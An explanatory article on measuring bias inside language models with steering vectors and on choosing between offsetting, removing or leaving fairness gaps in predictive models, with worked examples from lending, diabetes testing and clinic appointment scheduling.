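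A stronger sign would be that race affects the model's estimate of something relevant to the decision, such as an applicant's reliability. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* similarly defines a model as biased if an irrelevant attribute, such as race, influences its internal assessment of someone's abilities. To measure that assessment, it compares the activations for sentences by self-described experts and novices, then calculates how far a new prompt's activations extend in the expert direction.

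In a hiring test with 111 résumés, this expertise score varied between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The evidence is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones, so the score evidently did not determine that model's decisions. In a separate test with career questions, the paper's discussion reports racial differences in the score, but a figure caption describes the differences by race and gender as insignificant. Gemma-2-9B also gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, contrary to the usual stereotype.

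A relevant association may have no effect on what a model writes. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment. A direction separating Republican from Democratic text remained usable in the aligned model, but the aligned model's responses to 84 prompts varied much less along that direction than the base model's did. Strengthening individual partisan features made the base model write partisan text, but the aligned model's text stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole direction had changed the aligned model's text, so alignment had not fully disconnected the direction from the model's output.

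Internal differences matter more directly when other software uses a model's vectors. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) notes that image search and automated screening can use vectors from models that process both images and text. Such a system bypasses anything the model learned about answering fairly, so it could pick up bias from the vectors, much as a résumé classifier could from word embeddings.

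### What large steering vectors can show

Steering also creates conditions that may never occur in normal use. In the mortgage experiment, a multiplier of 1 would shift an application's activations by μ, the average difference between Black and White names. The positive multipliers ranged from 5 to 40. Since μ was about 1% of the size of the activations at layer 24, a multiplier of 40 added a vector about 40% as large as the activations.

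*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the model that normal inputs never reach. Suppose a unit switches on only when a certain value exceeds 10, and applications normally produce values between 2 and 6. A Black name raises the value by 0.2 on average, so the unit stays off whatever the name. An intervention that adds 40 times this difference raises an application's value from 4 to 12, which switches the unit on and makes the model deny the loan. The experiment would appear to reveal a hidden racial bias, although that unit had never affected a real decision.

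It is unclear how often this happens. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four models to develop a way of detecting them, then looked for natural ones in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but that test kept the intervention away from the directions the model normally uses. The tests covered grammar and pronouns, and the method can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen multiplied average differences by at most 5, so the low rates are limited evidence about the effects of a multiplier of 40.

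Changing the name on an application is a more natural test because the resulting difference is the size the model would normally encounter. In Gemma, this changed 22 of 1,500 decisions and gave neither group a clear advantage. For that prompt, the internal difference had almost no effect on who got a loan.

Other prompts could give a different result, as prompts describing an employer did in résumé screening. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that they could bring the bias back into Gemma's decisions. This is good evidence that the equal approval rates are fragile, but weaker evidence of an existing prejudice, because any model that recognises race could probably be made to discriminate by it.

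Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors examine both a model's outputs and its internal representations. Testing a wider range of outputs would also help. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), changing the gender of the name at the end of a message had almost no effect on the models' responses, but phrasing associated with women or men changed the responses' complexity and style. An audit that varied only the names would have missed the effect of phrasing.

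Internal measurements can also show the opposite bias from the outputs. In the study of vision-language models, the models declined to state the gender of an ambiguous figure when asked directly, but treated it as male for most occupations in less direct tests. They did so even when their internal representations leaned female. The imbalance was already present in the base model, and alignment increased it.

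## How to choose between offsetting, removal and neither

Developers who find a gap between groups can offset it, remove its cause, or leave the model alone and change something else. The best choice depends mainly on where the gap comes from, but also on what they can change, what the law allows, how much data they have and who is harmed by mistakes.

### What causes the gap?

A gap can come from a faulty model or from a real difference between groups, and a correction that helps in one case can cause harm in the other. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors show the harm with survey data on diabetes, which affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian patients and 69% of white patients, which violates demographic parity. To test 75% of each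 group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would get a test that isn't worthwhile.

This gap needs neither an offset nor a removal, because the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that if the estimates are accurate and testing one patient doesn't affect another, the policy that is best for each patient violates demographic parity for almost any set of risk distributions.

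Blum and Stangl (2019) start from the opposite assumptions in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their model, the two groups truly have the same share of good cases, and even the best possible rule is wrong about the same fraction η of people in each group. The training data make group B look worse because they omit some of its good cases at random, record some of them as bad, or both.

Suppose a lender's best rule would approve 300 people in group A and 100 in group B, and η is 30%. In A, 210 repay and 90 default. In B, 70 repay and 30 default, but the data include only 40% of B's repayers, so the lender sees 28 repayments and 30 defaults. A model that maximises accuracy on these records will refuse everyone in B, because refusing them makes 28 mistakes and approving them makes 30.

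Now suppose the lender trains the model under an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. To refuse everyone in B, the model would have to refuse everyone in A too. That would add 120 mistakes in A to save 2 in B. Blum and Stangl prove that when the data are missing good cases, the constraint recovers the best rule for both groups as long as

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

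where r is B's share of the population and β is the share of B's good cases that the data keep. (A second condition matters only if the data also lose bad cases.) In the example, r is 1/4 and β is 0.4, so the left side is 0.295.

The method works because losing repayers at random doesn't change the share of remaining repayers whom the best rule approves, so that rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty data. Other constraints are less dependable. Equalized odds still works when repayers are missing, but not when they are recorded as defaulters, because approving them then counts as an error. Demographic parity can fail even when η is zero. If the best rule approves half of each group and half of B's repayers are missing from the data, the rule approves only a third of B's remaining records and violates the constraint.

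Under these assumptions, equal opportunity removes the bias, since the lender ends up with the model that correct data would have produced. But the proof requires equal base rates. If the best rule approves 50% of A and 20% of B, and η is 10%, the rule approves 90% of the repayers in A but only 69% of those in B. The equal opportunity constraint would then exclude the best rule even if the data were perfect. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, but the most accurate classifier must still already be fair.

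The two papers don't contradict each other, because they describe different situations. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's diabetes example, the estimates are accurate and the groups really differ, while in the setting Blum and Stangl study, the data is flawed and the groups don't really differ. A developer needs evidence from outside the training data to know which situation applies.

Equal base rates don't show that the data need no correction either. Suppose group B has 200 good cases and 600 bad ones, but two thirds of the bad cases are missing from the data and half of the good ones are recorded as bad. That leaves 400 records, of which 100 are marked good. This rate of 25% matches the true rate, so an analyst who compared base rates would find nothing to correct, although half of the good cases have the wrong label.

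### Is the error known, stable and uniform within the group?

Developers who know that their labels are biased but can't collect new ones may be able to reweight them. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness standard, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. In their algorithm for demographic parity, this means that for every member of the disadvantaged group

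true odds of a good outcome = recorded odds × e^λ

where λ depends on the amount of bias. If e^λ is 3, a recorded chance of 25% becomes 50%, and a recorded chance of 50% becomes 75%. To get this effect, the developer gives the group's good outcomes three times the weight of its bad ones in training. The algorithm finds λ by training a model, measuring the gap, adjusting λ and training again.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in the mix of people. They tested this on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Training on the faulty labels gave 88.2% accuracy. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% reached with the true labels, while post-processing reached only 89.8%. However, they told the algorithm that 10% of the digits should be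 2s, and an employer or lender rarely knows the true rate.

Reweighting also produced the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons on five standard fairness datasets, but those datasets have no true labels to check against. On a dataset of crime in American communities, reweighting for demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. The data can't show whether many of the recorded labels were wrong or the method erased real differences.

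Reweighting applies the same factor e^λ to everyone in the group, so it has the same weakness as the 5-point bonus in the credit example. If one manager underrated the women on his team and the other managers were fair, reweighting would raise every woman's rating, while correcting that manager's ratings would help only the women he underrated. An offset is safest when the error is about the same for the whole group and unlikely to change.

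### Does the attribute carry information the task needs?

Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If a model leaves out race, its 1.5% risk threshold is in effect about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, so deleting the attribute creates a bias in this case. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a race-blind tool may still be worth using, for example if patients trust it more, and note that the loss from leaving out race is sometimes small.

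One simple check is to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score and the person's group. If the coefficient on group is far from zero, people with the same score have different risks depending on their group. The developer can then add group as an input to the model, or look for a measurement that explains the difference, as cystatin C partly does for kidney function.

A model can pass this check and still treat a group badly. When the researchers simulated errors in the recorded age and body mass of Asian patients, the risk estimates moved towards the group average, and the share of these patients above the threshold rose from 81% to 97%. Each score still matched the average risk of the patients who received it. A higher cut-off for Asian patients would reduce the number of tests, but doctors would need better measurements to know which patients to leave out.

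### Can the model be retrained?

Removal usually requires access to the data or the model. A developer with that access can also enforce equality during training instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. Researchers disagree about which approach reduces accuracy less.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues prove in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that post-processing can be much less accurate than training a model to satisfy equalized odds. In a version of their example, half of all borrowers repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time and savings alone 80%, and the two are unrelated among people with the same outcome. A model that outputs only yes or no is most accurate if it ignores savings. Its output then depends on group alone, so post-processing can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which is right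 half the time. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds could use savings and be right 80% of the time.

The result changes if the model outputs a probability:

| Group | Savings | Chance of repaying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher repayment | Good | 97% |
| Higher repayment | Poor | 69% |
| Lower repayment | Good | 31% |
| Lower repayment | Poor | 3% |

If the lender sets a cut-off of 80% for the first group and 20% for the other, it approves exactly the people with good savings. Post-processing now reaches 80% as well, because the scores still contain information about savings. Woodworth and colleagues show that post-processing can fail again if the model outputs probabilities but is limited to a few features, since the model may then drop savings.

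Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for such failures in practice. Hardt co-invented the post-processing method they tested. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys, using 20 combinations of model and fairness method. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because the other methods often started from more accurate models, and because those methods could leave a small gap while post-processing had to close it completely.

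To compare the models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt first chose the group cut-offs that made each model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness, a step they call "unprocessing". They then took the most accurate model and chose new cut-offs for it that allowed gaps of various sizes. In every evaluation, that model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

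Fairness methods in training can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate starting model had been trained with one. Tomar's tests on census data also showed that post-processing can have significant drawbacks.

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, favour adjusting the weights of a trained network. Their simplest method repeatedly multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, then keeps the most accurate version whose gap is below 0.05. On three tables of personal records and a collection of celebrity photographs, their methods did significantly better than three kinds of post-processing. They acknowledge that they optimised their methods directly for the measure used in the comparison, while the post-processing methods were designed for other targets.

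Cruz and Hardt did not test these methods, so they haven't refuted the result. But their most accurate models were all based on gradient-boosted decision trees, which tend to do well on tabular data, whereas Savani and colleagues corrected neural networks. Post-processing may have done worse in the 2020 tests partly because it started from weaker scores. Cruz and Hardt also left out images and text, where the case for adjusting the network is stronger.

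In 2025, Eberhard and colleagues compared their correction, which a developer fits after training, with adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that is trained to predict each person's group. The two methods gave similar trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on records of income, credit and reoffending, which narrows the disagreement further. The correction adjusts each prediction using the person's features, so it can do more than move a cut-off.

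For tabular data, a developer with good probability scores probably loses little by correcting the scores afterwards instead of changing the model. Changing the model is worthwhile when the outputs are yes-or-no, the model is very simple, or the data are images or text. But none of these comparisons can show whether a method removed label bias, because they all measured accuracy against the recorded labels.

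### Is group membership known, and is it lawful to use?

Separate cut-offs require each person's group at the moment of decision, which US law forbids in hiring. US lenders can't use race or sex in credit decisions either. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, propose a correction for lenders that needs group data only while the developer is fitting it. The new score is

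f(x) − θ · w(x)

where f(x) is the original score, w(x) is a set of functions of the applicant's other features, and θ contains the weights that give the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Two applicants with identical features get identical scores, whatever their race. The correction can only work through features that differ between groups, though, so it also changes the scores of people in other groups who share those features.

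Group records may also be wrong. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 40% and 60%, and a quarter of the people in each are recorded in the wrong group. The recorded groups then have rates of 45% and 55%, so the gap appears to be half its real size. An analyst who knows how often the records are wrong can work out the real gap. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) applies this idea to group records deliberately scrambled to protect privacy. Its correction equalises error rates between the real groups, but a person recorded in the wrong group can still get the wrong adjustment.

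### Is the gap large enough to measure?

Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many records are enough to tell a gap of size α from no gap at all:

n > 16 × log(32/δ) ÷ (α² × P)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion, and P is the share of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as people in group B who repaid. For a 10-point gap, a 5% chance of error and a P of 5%, the formula gives about 207,000 records. This guarantee is very conservative, and an ordinary statistical test needs far fewer. The test's margin of error is about 5 points with 400 people in the smallest combination and many more in the others. With either method, detecting a gap half the size takes four times as many records. Correcting small gaps may also help less, as Narla's tests suggested.

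The gap can depend on chance in training too. Savani and colleagues trained the same type of network from ten random starting points on each of three datasets, and the bias varied about ten times as much as the accuracy. A developer with a small gap could therefore train several versions, choose the least biased, and measure its gap again on new data to check that the result wasn't due to chance.

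### Who pays for the correction, and who ends it?

In the diabetes example, the best threshold is the cost of a test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, doctors should test anyone with a risk above 2%. Moving a patient's threshold away from this level leaves that patient worse off on average, and nobody else gains.

In lending and college admissions, a decision about one applicant affects others. A lender may reasonably give up some profit to lend more to a disadvantaged group, as long as it doesn't lend to people whom a default would hurt. A college that wants both strong grades and a diverse class has to trade one against the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend making such trade-offs openly, for instance by asking the public how to balance the goals, instead of using a parity formula to settle them. An offset can be a sensible policy if someone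 chooses its size for a stated reason.

Someone also needs to be responsible for an offset, or it can stay in use for decades, as the race factor in kidney tests did. Whoever introduces an offset should record the error it compensates for, how they estimated its size, when they will measure it again and what would make the offset unnecessary. If nobody will do this, removal is safer even if it takes more work at the start, although a retrained model also needs checking.

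### A clinic's missed appointments

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books any slot with a predicted risk of at least 20%. If both patients turn up, one has to wait. The clinic looks at a year of records, with 1,000 appointments for each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded as missed | 100 | 220 |
| Cancelled in time but recorded as missed | 0 | 50 |
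| Missed because of poor transport | 0 | 70 |
| Missed for other reasons | 100 | 100 |

The recorded gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 3, so it is large enough to act on. Phone logs show that one of the clinic's lines, used mainly by group B patients, doesn't pass cancellations to the booking system, which explains 5 of the points. Staff call the patients who really did miss appointments and learn that an unreliable bus route explains the other 7.

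An offset that closed the whole gap would lower group B's average predicted risk from 22% to 10%, although 17% of its patients miss their appointments. Reweighting the records towards demographic parity would also underestimate the group's risk, because it relies on the assumption that the groups actually miss appointments equally often. Aiming for equal opportunity is not guaranteed to find the best model here either, because the base rates differ.

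Removal is the right choice for the false absences. The clinic can repair the phone line, correct the 50 records and retrain the model without knowing anyone's group. Retraining then lowers the scores of patients who cancelled properly, but not of those who simply didn't come.

Older records need a temporary offset. Suppose the model also counts each patient's missed appointments over the past two years, but the phone logs go back only one year. Some patients who use the faulty line still have false absences on file that the clinic can't identify. If the clinic finds that the retrained model overestimates these patients' risk by 6 points on average, it can subtract 6 points from their scores. The old absences will drop out of the two-year count over the next 12 months. If they are spread evenly, the offset should fall to 4.5 points after three months, 3 after six and 1.5 after nine, and end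 after a year.

Some of these patients have no false absences, so the offset will make their scores too low. This will occasionally leave a slot empty, but the clinic can bear that more easily than a patient can bear a long wait. The clinic could instead ignore all data more than a year old, which would avoid the need for an offset but discard useful information about every patient. The clinic should also get legal advice, because if most callers on that line share a language, adjusting scores by line could amount to adjusting them by national origin.

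The clinic should address the transport gap by changing its service. The model correctly predicts that patients on the unreliable bus route miss more appointments. Deleting their addresses would make its predictions worse, and lowering their scores would hide which patients need help. The clinic could offer them rides, phone consultations or appointments at times when the buses run. It could also use high scores to decide whom to offer a ride, so that those patients get help instead of a longer wait.

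If the rides prevent 50 of the 70 absences, group B's true rate falls from 17% to 12%, but a model trained on last year's corrected records will still predict 17%. Unless the clinic retrains the model on appointments made after the rides began, the clinic will keep double-booking patients who now turn up.
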